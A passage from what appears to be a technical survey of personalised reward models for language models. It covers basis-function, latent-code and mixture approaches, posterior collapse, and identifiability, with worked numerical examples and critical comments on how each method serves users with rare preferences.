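The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are basis reward functions, and they play the part of the prototypes.

The method comes from recommender systems, where a table might have a row for each user, a column for each film, and the user's reward in each cell. Most cells are empty, but if every row is a mixture of the same few patterns, a handful of ratings is enough to fill in the rest. A table for text would need a column for every possible prompt and response, which is infeasible, so LoRe learns functions that can score any response. In the version that takes the least compute to train, an existing reward model supplies the embedding, and training only has to learn one matrix that maps it to $K$ scores.

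PAL's model B is a special case, with $\phi_k(x,y) = \langle f(y), g_k(x)\rangle$. LoRe keeps PAL's constraint on the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. It fits everything by minimising

$$\sum_{u} \frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} -\log \sigma\big(r(x,u,y^+) - r(x,u,y^-)\big)$$

where the inner sum runs over the $n_u$ pairs of user $u$. Dividing by $n_u$ gives each user the same influence on the basis functions, however many pairs they supply. PAL's loss adds up pairs, so people who rate a lot count for more. LoRe's version protects users with little data, but a group that makes up 5% of users still contributes only about 5% of the terms.

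The constraint imposes the same limit as in the triangle, because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. If three basis functions score response A above response B by 2, 1 and 0.5, every user the model can represent scores A higher by at least 0.5. The predicted probability of choosing A is therefore at least 62%, even for someone who always picks B.

Bose and colleagues report that LoRe generalises better to unseen users than earlier methods. In a later rerun on PRISM, discussed below, LoRe performed about as well as a pooled reward.

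### Unconstrained weights and well-chosen questions

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same weighted sum but let the weights be any real numbers. In the example above, a weight of −1 on the second function and 0 on the others gives a gap of −1, so the model can now represent a user who prefers B. The model fails to represent a user only if their taste depends on something that none of the basis functions measures.

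This freedom makes training less stable. The weights and the basis functions multiply each other, so the loss has many local minima and the result depends on where training starts. The method, PReF, therefore begins with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table. It applies this to a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair. This works best when many users judge the same pairs, but PRISM's participants rarely rated the same text.

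PReF then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty is necessary because the choices don't determine the basis functions uniquely. Doubling every function and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does replacing the functions with mixtures of one another and adjusting the weights to match. Some of these mixtures also leave the penalty unchanged, so a basis function doesn't necessarily correspond to a recognisable taste.

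With the basis functions fixed, fitting a new user is ordinary logistic regression. PReF also chooses each question by looking for the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. Suppose there are two basis functions, the penalty is half the squared size of the weights, and the first pair differed by 2 on the first function and not at all on the second. After the user answers, the uncertainty is about 0.75 for a pair that differs by 1 on only the first function, and still 1 for a pair that differs by 1 on only the second, so the next question should test the second function. PReF can have a language model write two responses that differ in the desired way.

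On simulated users, PReF needed only five answers to predict choices better than a standard reward model, though Shenfeld and colleagues recommend ten to twenty. Real people preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of personalisation from the benefit of optimising for any reward at all.

The penalty also pulls the weights of people who answer few questions towards zero, where all responses have equal rewards and every prediction is a coin flip. PAL's default for a new user, the average of the seen users, is a much better guess for most people, but it may be worse than a coin flip for someone with rare preferences.

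### Users who are hard to learn

With so few answers per person, a good starting point matters. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to find one, training a model to perform well after adapting. Training of this kind generally imitates the arrival of a new user. It adjusts a user's parameters on a few of their pairs, measures the loss on their other pairs, and changes the starting point so that the next adjustment works better. The paper's method is called Meta Reward Modeling, and its objective puts extra emphasis on users whose preferences are hard to learn.

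Such an emphasis could help minorities. Suppose 95 users have a loss of 0.3 each after adapting and five have a loss of 1.5 each. The five contribute 21% of the total loss. If training uses a simple form of this emphasis and weights each user's loss by its own size, their share rises to 57%, so training more heavily penalizes a starting point that ignores them.

Users can be hard to learn for different reasons. Someone who answers at random has an expected loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ under any model, more than twice that of the 95 in the example. Emphasising high losses therefore gives more weight to careless users as well as to those with unusual tastes, although only the second group's answers contain preferences the model can learn.

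### Weights with a measure of uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) add an estimate of how reliable each user's weights are. They train an encoder instead of fitting the weights by trial and error. The encoder is a network that takes a user's pairs and outputs a location in a 64-dimensional space, along with a variance that measures how uncertain the location is.

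The encoder produces a separate estimate from each pair, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with a small variance. In one dimension, an estimate of 0 with variance 1 and an estimate of 3 with variance 0.5 combine to 2 with variance 1/3. Adding pairs always reduces the combined variance, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the estimates agree. If the second estimate had been 30 instead of 3, the combined variance would still be 1/3. Lee and colleagues want the variance to reflect both scarce data and varied preferences, but this way of combining pairs captures scarce data much more directly.

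Each basis function also has a location and a variance in the same space, and the user's weights depend on the distance to each:

$$w_{u,k} = \frac{e^{-d(u,k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(u,j)/\tau}}$$

Here $d$ is a squared distance that compares locations and spreads, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest basis dominates. The weights are again positive and sum to one, so the limit on blends still applies. Placing a new user takes one pass through the encoder. On PRISM this step took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

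The training loss also changes. For each pair, let $\mu$ be the user's weighted average of the basis functions' reward gaps, and $s^2$ the weighted variance of those gaps around $\mu$. The predicted probability of the user's choice becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary number 3.14, not the policy. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two functions with gaps of 3 and −1. Then $\mu = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$, and the predicted probability is 65% instead of 73%. The response with the higher reward stays the same, so the change affects accuracy only through training. If the user actually chose the other response, the push on $\mu$ drops from 0.73 to 0.41.

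That makes training less sensitive to doubtful pairs. But $s^2$ is large whenever a user's weights are spread over functions that disagree, which can also happen when the user's taste really is mixed. Such a user has less influence on the basis functions, which could matter for a minority whose preferences fall between the common patterns.

Two further terms in the loss keep the basis functions apart and draw users' locations towards them. Removing the first term lowered average accuracy over seen and unseen users from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 58.2% on PRISM.

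The full method, variational reward factorisation, had the highest accuracy in every comparison that Lee and colleagues ran. For unseen users on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, it reached 95.1%, against 90.5% for a pooled reward. On PRISM it reached 61.6% against 60.2%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. PAL, LoRe and PReF all fell below the pooled reward on the PersonalLLM test. A pooled reward can reach 90% with such varied users because every pair consists of a user's favourite and least favourite responses, and the least favourite is often one that nearly everyone dislikes.

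Lee and colleagues grouped unseen users by number of pairs and by estimated uncertainty, and their method performed best in each group. They did not group users by how rare their preferences were. When a user has few pairs, the term that draws users towards the basis functions should help if their preferences are common, but it could equally pull them towards the wrong pattern if their preferences are rare.

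### How users must differ

All these methods rely on training to find the right basis functions. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks what must be true of the users for this to be possible.

Suppose every user in the training data gives equal weight to two basis functions. Response A scores $(2, 0)$ on them and response B scores $(0, 1)$, so everyone values A at 2 and B at 1. A different pair of functions, which scores A at $(0, 2)$ and B at $(1, 0)$, gives the same totals and fits the choices equally well. But for a new user who cares only about the first function, the original pair predicts a preference for A by 2, and the alternative predicts a preference for B by 1. More data from equal-weight users cannot show which pair is right.

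What has to vary is the balance between the weights. A user with weights $(2,2)$ feels more strongly than one with $(1,1)$ but adds no information about the separate functions. A user with weights $(1,0)$ does. In general, the weight vectors must point in enough different directions to span the whole space, which means that the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

has full rank. Kang shows that this is sufficient. The exact condition in the theorem is weaker and covers only those directions in which a change to the basis functions could alter somebody's best response.

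The theorem concerns regret, the reward that users lose when the system's top choice isn't their true favourite. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that repeatedly refits the model and acts on its latest estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users, a bounded set of possible models, and a minimum gap between each user's best response and the next best.

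The second half may be vacuous, however. Kang also proves a fast learning rate for a fixed dataset from the same assumptions, but without the diversity condition. This is possible because changing the basis functions without changing any user's rewards can't change any user's best response, and the minimum gap rules out borderline cases. The same reasoning suggests the diversity condition holds whenever the other assumptions do. In the example, the equal-weight users get their favourite response with either pair of functions. Only the newcomer is harmed, and a theorem about a fixed set of users doesn't cover newcomers.

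The full-rank condition is still a useful guide to what a dataset needs to serve new users. It also gives developers a reason to recruit people with unusual preferences, whose choices may be the only ones that distinguish two basis functions. But full rank is a yes-or-no property. If 99% of users have weights $(1,0)$ and 1% have weights $(0,1)$, the matrix has full rank, but everything the model learns about the second function comes from that 1%.

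### Clusters of similar users

The models described so far are compact networks that output scores. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model that writes out its reasoning. The model reads some of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want for the current request, writes weighted criteria, and scores each response against them.

Its prototypes are clusters. An embedding model converts the written descriptions into vectors, and K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts them into 50 groups. Further training adjusts each group's centre to help predict the choices of that group's users. The method assigns each new user to the nearest centre instead of a blend of centres.

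The prototypes come into play when the model scores a response. It produces $m$ scores from different readings of the user's own history, and $n$ more from the histories of the most similar users in the same cluster. The final score adds the average of the first set to the average of the second:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}$$

As written, the similar users together count as much as the user does, whatever $m$ and $n$ are.

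Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over the best earlier models, and a further 3% or so from the extra scores. Most of that second gain doesn't come from the prototypes, as their results with an 8-billion-parameter model show:

| Scores combined for each response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 own | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 own, 4 similar | 73.7% | 66.2% |
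| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 own, 8 similar | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own, 8 similar | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own, 16 similar | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Replacing half of the user's own scores with those of similar users adds less than half a percentage point when there are eight scores in total. With sixteen, it adds about one point on Arena and 0.8 on PRISM. The standard errors are around 1.6 points on Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, so even the larger differences could be chance. Using similar users does seem to reduce the need for more readings of the same history, since 24 mixed scores did slightly better than 32 of the user's own. But adding sixteen similar users made the predictions worse than adding no extra scores, perhaps because the later ones were not very similar. A user with rare preferences may run out of good matches much sooner.

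Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked whether accuracy is lower for small clusters of users. On PRISM, the clusters ranged from 18 to 930 samples, and their accuracies from 58% to 75%. The average accuracy with each cluster counted equally was 65.2%, almost identical to the 65.3% over all samples, which suggests that small clusters do about as well as large ones on average. But the clusters group users by the model's own descriptions of them. If the model describes someone with a rare preference in the same terms as the majority, its errors on that person count towards a large cluster.

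## Users as codes inferred from their past choices

Prototypes restrict each user to a combination of a few shared patterns. A reward model can instead take an unconstrained vector for each user, which developers can either store or compute.

P-RLHF, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), stores a vector for each user ID and adjusts it using that user's preference pairs. People who arrive after training all get the same generic vector. Their choices have no effect until someone trains the model on those choices, although a written description of the new user can help if the developer has one. The method compared with PAL in the test on Reddit summaries worked this way, which is why it did much worse for unseen users than for seen ones.

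In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead train an encoder to compute the vector, called a latent code, from a user's past pairwise choices. With this method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the encoder needs only a few choices from a new user to produce a code, without further training. Lee and colleagues' later method also uses an encoder this way, but converts its output into weights on basis functions.

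### From past pairs to a reward

VPL turns a user's history into a reward in five steps:

1. A pretrained language model converts every prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the two embeddings in each of the user's past pairs, along with the record of which response the user chose.
3. An attention layer merges the results for all the pairs into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each number in the code.
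4. The algorithm draws a code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise from a standard Gaussian distribution.
5. The reward model takes the embedding of a new response together with $z$, and outputs the score $r(x,z,y)$.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together. With $D_u$ for the user's past pairs and $q(z \mid D_u)$ for the encoder's distribution over codes, it maximises

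$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,z,y^+) - r(x,z,y^-)\big)\Big] \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, except that the rewards depend on the code. It favours codes that help predict the user's other choices, which pushes apart the codes of users with different tastes.

The second term penalises codes for departing from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 for every number in the code. For one number, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 2.3 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every history its own isolated and very precise code, which would fit the training data but be of little use for new users. The penalty also keeps codes in a known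 region, so developers can train a policy for many kinds of user by drawing codes from the standard Gaussian. The penalty's weight $\kappa$ is one in the original formula, but later work uses much smaller values.

Users with large gaps between their rewards can dominate the training of such a policy, because the rewards for different codes need not cover similar ranges. To prevent this, Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would choose the response over others in the data. This average is a Borda count for a single user, whereas a pooled reward implicitly computes one across users.

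The variance also shows which questions would reveal most about a user. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), by Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover, also works from examples but doesn't compress them into a code. It trains a separate transformer on many groups of people. Given a group's preferences among the answers to some questions, the transformer predicts the group's preferences on a new question. An unseen group therefore needs only a few examples and no extra training. But the method predicts choices among fixed answers, as Poddar and colleagues note, whereas VPL scores long responses. When the examples describe a group's average, a member who disagrees with the group still gets the group's prediction.

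Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each judged responses by a single quality. With two types of user, one caring about helpfulness and the other about honesty, VPL was 74.8% accurate using GPT-2 and 76.4% using Llama-2-7B, while the pooled reward was 49.8% and 47.2% accurate. With four types, VPL was 61.5% accurate using GPT-2, compared with 53.5% for the pooled reward.

These tests favour personalisation. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all users agreed, so with two types of user the pooled reward was unlikely to do better than chance. They also drew each user's history from a fixed set of 100 pairs, or 16 for Llama. They compare this set to a survey from which each user answers two to eight questions. An encoder that works well on familiar pairs may do worse on whatever history a real user has.

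### How the reward model comes to ignore the code

VPL can fail during training through posterior collapse. The encoder's parameters are random at first, so the code is little more than noise. The prompt and the responses are informative from the beginning, so the reward model first learns to use them to predict what most users choose, and it gives the code little weight.

Once the code barely affects the reward model's predictions, the first term of the objective provides almost no signal for improving the encoder. The penalty still pulls every mean towards 0 and every variance towards 1. Eventually the encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone, so the code carries no information about the user and the reward model becomes a pooled reward.

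In the earlier population, where 80 users favour A and 20 favour B, collapse raises the loss more for the minority. If the code identified each user's group, the average loss per choice would be 0.33 for every user. After collapse, the model predicts A for everyone, as the pooled reward did, and the average loss rises to 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority.

A small minority also makes collapse more likely. Using the code reduces the average loss by 0.25 when 20 of 100 users are dissenters, but by only 0.03 when two are, which gives training a much weaker signal for learning the code.

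The original objective makes matters worse, because it charges the full penalty for each predicted choice. For any code distribution $q$ and standard Gaussian $p$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big]$$

The right-hand side averages over all codes and uses no information about the user. In the 80/20 example, a pooled reward can make the same prediction with no penalty, so at $\kappa = 1$ a model gains nothing by using the code.

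Reducing the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL with penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003 and counted how many of the code's 1,024 numbers varied noticeably between users. With four types of user, none did at any weight, with either of two Llama models. With two types and the smaller model, the share was 0% at the lowest weight, 88% at the middle one and 14% at the highest. If the penalty alone caused collapse, the share should have been highest at the lowest weight.

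Even a code that varies may be useless. In the 88% case, VPL's accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points above the pooled reward's.

### The test of reversing every choice

Kim and Kim plotted users' codes on a plane to compare codes that worked with codes that had collapsed. In a simple dataset called Pets, two types of user agree on their favourite and least favourite animals but disagree about cats and dogs. The codes of these two types formed separate clusters. On the harder data about helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities, the codes of different types merged into one cluster.

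They then took each Pets user's history and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, creating an imaginary user with exactly opposite choices. An encoder that has learned anything about choices should respond to this. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the mean of the code changed sign and the variance stayed the same. With the 8-billion-parameter model, neither changed, even though the input described the opposite person. (VPL still reached 75% accuracy on Pets with the larger model, against 61% for a pooled reward, so its code can't have been completely uninformative in every run.)

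The remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), makes this reversal part of training. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of the variance, it adds a small multiple of the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first part is 1 if reversing the choices leaves the mean unchanged, and 0 if it reverses the mean's direction. The second part, weighted by $\eta$, keeps the variance stable.

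SPL makes two further changes. It passes the code through a series of transformations that can turn the Gaussian into a more complicated distribution, for instance one with several peaks. The encoder produces extra information $c$ to control them, which SPL splits into

$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

The first changes sign when the choices are reversed, and SPL uses it to shift the code. The second stays the same, and SPL uses it to stretch or shrink the code. SPL also changes the reward model, which now uses the code to rescale and shift each response's embedding before scoring it.

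| Simulated users and Llama model | Pooled reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3 billion parameters | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8 billion | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, 3 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

SPL's code didn't collapse at any of the penalty weights. The gains are solid with four types of user but only about one point with two. They also depend on how much history each user has. When each user had two to four pairs instead of up to eight, the smaller model's advantage over the pooled reward with four types fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. With two types, the pooled reward scored 62%, compared with 47% to 50% in Poddar and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that the two versions of the data differ, so VPL's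 scores in the two papers aren't comparable.

The reversal loss doesn't explain most of the improvement in the larger model. Used alone, it left all of the code inactive, and removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by just 0.13 points. In the smaller model, removing it lowered accuracy by three points. However, the transformations also use reversed histories. Replacing the transformations with a standard version that doesn't separate $c_d$ from $c_s$ lowered accuracy by about two points in both models.

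An encoder can pass the reversal test without distinguishing real users from one another. For example, an encoder that has learned only that people prefer accurate answers to nonsense could give every real user the code $v$ and every reversed user $-v$, and it would pass perfectly. Detecting this requires comparing real users with one another, as the count of varying numbers does.

### Codes from survey answers

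*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a code matters, using data from real people. Its encoder combines VPL with the reversal loss, and takes a person's survey answers as input instead of their choices between chatbot responses. The main data come from 5,652 US and UK respondents to the World Values Survey, who each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and trust.

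The encoder outputs a code of 32 numbers. Because one encoder may fit some people badly, VISTA adjusts each code over 100 small steps to better match the person's known answers, with a penalty for moving far from the encoder's estimate. A second network converts the code into a steering vector, which VISTA adds to the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it answers questions. The language model's parameters never change.

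For each respondent, Xu and colleagues compared steering the model with that person's own code, the average code, and someone else's code. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out answers that the steered model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Own code | Average code | Someone else's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9% | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| PrimeX | 63.3% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
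| Food2D | 61.4% | 50.4% | 49.4% |

The scores differ between columns, which wouldn't happen if the model ignored the code, so the code hasn't collapsed. But the gap between scores with a person's own code and with someone else's overstates the benefit of personalisation, because a wrong code can lower the score. On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, more than half of the 5.3-point gap comes from someone else's code being worse than the average one. Food2D simulates users with just two tastes, for spicy and for vegetarian food, and noise in their choices limits accuracy to 66%.

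Steering also lost much of what the encoder had learned. Before involving the language model, Xu and colleagues had a small model predict survey answers directly from the code. On the World Values Survey, its accuracy was 78.9% with the person's own code and 72.7% with no information about the person. The steered language model scored 64.9%, lower than the small model in either case. The same language model scored 62.3% when the person's answers were written into the prompt instead.

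VISTA can serve an unseen user even if they answered an unfamiliar questionnaire, because the encoder reads the text of the chosen answers, not question numbers. The PrimeX results used an encoder trained only on the World Values Survey, but Xu and colleagues trained the steering network on PrimeX answers.

Few people would answer 130 questions to set up a chatbot. VISTA therefore estimates which question would reveal most about the person's other answers, asks it, updates the code, and repeats. It stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the gain expected from the first. On the World Values Survey, this took about eight questions on average and kept 94% of the accuracy gained from the full history. The estimates come from earlier respondents, so they may be less reliable for someone with an unusual combination of answers. Xu and colleagues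 suggest asking such people more questions, but haven't built this into the system.

### Codes when the data stay with the user

Collecting people's choices in one place raises privacy concerns. Federated learning avoids this by training on each user's device, or client, and sending only model updates to a central server. Each client has very little data, so an encoder trained on it can easily collapse.

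Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, change what the penalty compares a code with. Instead of a standard Gaussian, client $i$ uses a mixture of other clients' code distributions:

$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau}}$$

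Each client learns its own values of $\pi_j$, which determine how much it relies on client $j$. The random noise $g_j$ varies the weights tried during training, and a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on a few clients. This technique, called Gumbel-softmax, makes nearly discrete choices while keeping the calculation smooth enough to train.

The mixture could help people with rare preferences. A code with mean 3 and variance 1 has a penalty of 4.5 against a standard Gaussian. If another client in the mixture has the same distribution and half the weight, the penalty is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But the mixture contains only clients from the previous round of training. If two of 100 clients share a rare preference and ten take part in each round, 81% of rounds include neither of them.

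Another loss term pulls each client's code towards one of two prototypes. The server assigns the prototypes by sorting clients into two groups of equal size. This suits clients split evenly between two types, but if eight are of one type and two of the other, three of the eight must share a prototype with the minority.

In the experiments, half the clients had data about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the tuned policy's responses against those of an untuned model. The new method won 63% of comparisons on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness for unseen clients, two to three points below its results for seen clients. A federated version of VPL with the ordinary penalty dropped more between seen and unseen clients, from 56% to 49% on helpfulness and from 84% to 75% on harmlessness. With clients split 80/20 in either direction, the new method still beat a pooled baseline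 by 12 to 21 points.

The published formulas make these gains hard to explain. The code adds a fixed amount to the scores for "A" and "B" regardless of what the responses contain, so it can represent a preference for whichever response comes first but not a preference for helpfulness. The training algorithm also computes the code from a user's choice between two responses, then uses the code to predict that same choice. The code might therefore help in training by revealing the answer, which it couldn't do for a choice a new user hasn't made yet.

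## Mixture models of hidden user groups

A mixture model assumes that every user belongs to one of $K$ groups and that all members of a group share one reward. This is much more restrictive than a latent code, which can place a user anywhere in a continuous space. Group membership is not recorded, so it has to be learned together with the rewards.

### The likelihood and the loop that fits it

Let $\eta_k$ be the share of users in group $k$, and $r_k$ that group's reward. If user $u$ made $n_u$ choices, the probability of the whole set is

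$$P(D_u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{i=1}^{n_u} \sigma\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+) - r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Training adjusts the group shares and rewards to maximise the sum of $\log P(D_u)$ over all users. In $P(D_u)$, the product over a user's choices is inside the sum over groups because the user stays in the same group for every choice. The data need user identifiers, because without them each choice would be treated as coming from a different user.

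The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the memberships and refitting the rewards:

1. Start with rough guesses for the $K$ rewards and shares.
2. For each user and group, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability $\gamma_{u,k}$ that the user belongs to the group:

$$\gamma_{u,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_i P_k(\text{choice } i)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_i P_l(\text{choice } i)}$$

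3. Set each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{u,k}$ over all users. Refit each reward $r_k$ on everyone's pairs, with user $u$'s pairs weighted by $\gamma_{u,k}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until little changes.

In the earlier population, 80% of users choose A with probability 0.9 and 20% choose B with probability 0.9. If each user makes three such choices and fitting starts from a guess of two equal groups that choose A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a user who picked B every time has a 0.77 probability of belonging to the second group, and a user who picked A every time has a 0.23 probability. Refitting with these weights gives groups of 63% and 37%, which choose A with probabilities 0.85 and 0.54. After another round, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.43, and the estimates approach the true values with further rounds.

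The starting guesses for the $K$ rewards have to differ. If they are identical, every user fits every group equally well. Each reward is then refitted on the same weighted data, so all $K$ stay identical and the model is equivalent to a single reward fitted to all users.

### Placing a user in a small group

In the example, the odds that a user belongs to the B group start at the ratio of the groups' sizes, which is 1 to 4 if the B group is 20% of users and 1 to 49 if it is 2%. Each choice of B then multiplies the odds by 9, and each choice of A divides them by 9.

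A user who picks B once therefore has a 0.69 probability of belonging to the B group when that group is larger, but only 0.16 when it is smaller. Out of 100 users in the second population, about ten majority members and fewer than two B group members pick B on any one occasion, so most users who pick B once are in the majority.

| B group's share of users | Choices per user | Membership probability after choosing B every time | Share of the B group's training weight that comes from its real members |
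|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.99 | 89% |
| 2% | 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 2% | 3 | 0.94 | 72% |

The last column covers the refitting step. With one choice per user, people outside the small group contribute 86% of the weight used to refit its reward. This does no harm if the model is already right, because refitting correct rewards on plenty of data leaves them unchanged. But until training reaches those rewards, a small group has little influence on its own reward.

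Once the rewards are known, a few choices are enough to identify a member of even a very small group. If one user in a thousand belongs to the group, five consistent choices give a membership probability of 98%. But this depends on the groups differing sharply. If members of each group chose their group's preferred response only 60% of the time, each choice would change the odds by a factor of just 1.5. A member of the 2% group would then need to choose B ten more times than A before the model assigned them a membership probability above 50%. That would take about 50 choices on average, more than twice what the median user in the filtered PRISM data provides.

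The same calculation applies to new users, with the rewards and group shares held fixed. The model initially gives a new user from the 2% group a 0.02 probability of belonging to it, and it keeps predicting A until the user has chosen B twice.

### When different populations give the same data

All this assumes that the data determine the groups. A model is identifiable if only one set of shares and rewards could have produced the observed choice probabilities. If it isn't, we couldn't tell which groups exist, even with unlimited data. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze".

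The simplest failure involves one anonymous comparison per person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population split evenly between two camps with exactly opposite rewards. If the first camp's reward gap between two responses is $d$, the share of people who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

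This holds for every pair of responses and however firm the camps are. A population in which everyone is undecided gives the same result.

This also matters when the camps are unequal in size. Suppose the minority in the 80/20 population wants the opposite of the majority on everything. The share choosing A is then $0.8\,\sigma(d) + 0.2\,\sigma(-d) = 0.6\,\sigma(d) + 0.2$. A population with 60% majority users and 40% undecided users gives the same share for every pair. From anonymous comparisons, a developer can't tell whether a fifth of users want the opposite of the majority or two fifths are undecided.

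Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that single comparisons don't contain the information a developer needs to avoid responses that please half the population and offend the other half. A developer may want to avoid such responses even when their average value is as high as that of a response everyone finds acceptable.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more optimistic result for two groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model over a fixed list of items. Every pair of items is compared, but there is no record of who made each comparison. If the list has at least five items, the choice probabilities determine both groups' rewards and their shares for almost all possible values.

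Four items aren't enough because they give fewer equations than unknowns. For $n$ items, each of the two groups has $n - 1$ reward differences, and the split between the groups adds one more unknown, for a total of $2n - 1$. Each pair of items gives one probability, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Four items therefore give seven unknowns and only six probabilities, while five give nine unknowns and ten probabilities. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution when the equations are nonlinear, so Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry to prove that there is one.

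"Almost all" allows for a set of exceptions with zero volume, which includes the exactly opposed camps. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but when they are close to it, the populations that could explain the data differ very little, and telling them apart takes a huge number of comparisons. The theorem doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, and it doesn't cover three or more groups. Chatbot data also rarely contain five responses to one prompt with every pair compared.

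### What more information per person adds

Linking each person's choices helps, but two choices per person on equivalent pairs are not enough to identify two groups. In the 80/20 population, 74% of choices go to A, and 65% of users pick A both times. The same figures would result if 60% of users always chose A and the other 40% chose it about 35% of the time. A third choice distinguishes the two populations, because 58% of users pick A all three times in the first and 62% in the second.

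Two choices can be enough when they concern different responses and the reward has a simple structure. Halpern and colleagues describe such results for rewards that are linear in known features. They also mention that the time a person takes to choose can show how strong the preference is, which the choice alone does not.

Another option is to show each person three responses instead of two. Suppose one camp's rewards for three responses are 2.2, 0 and −2.2, and an equally large opposing camp has the reverse. Undecided people would choose each response a third of the time. The two camps would choose the middle response only 10% of the time, since neither ranks it first, so they can now be told apart from undecided people.

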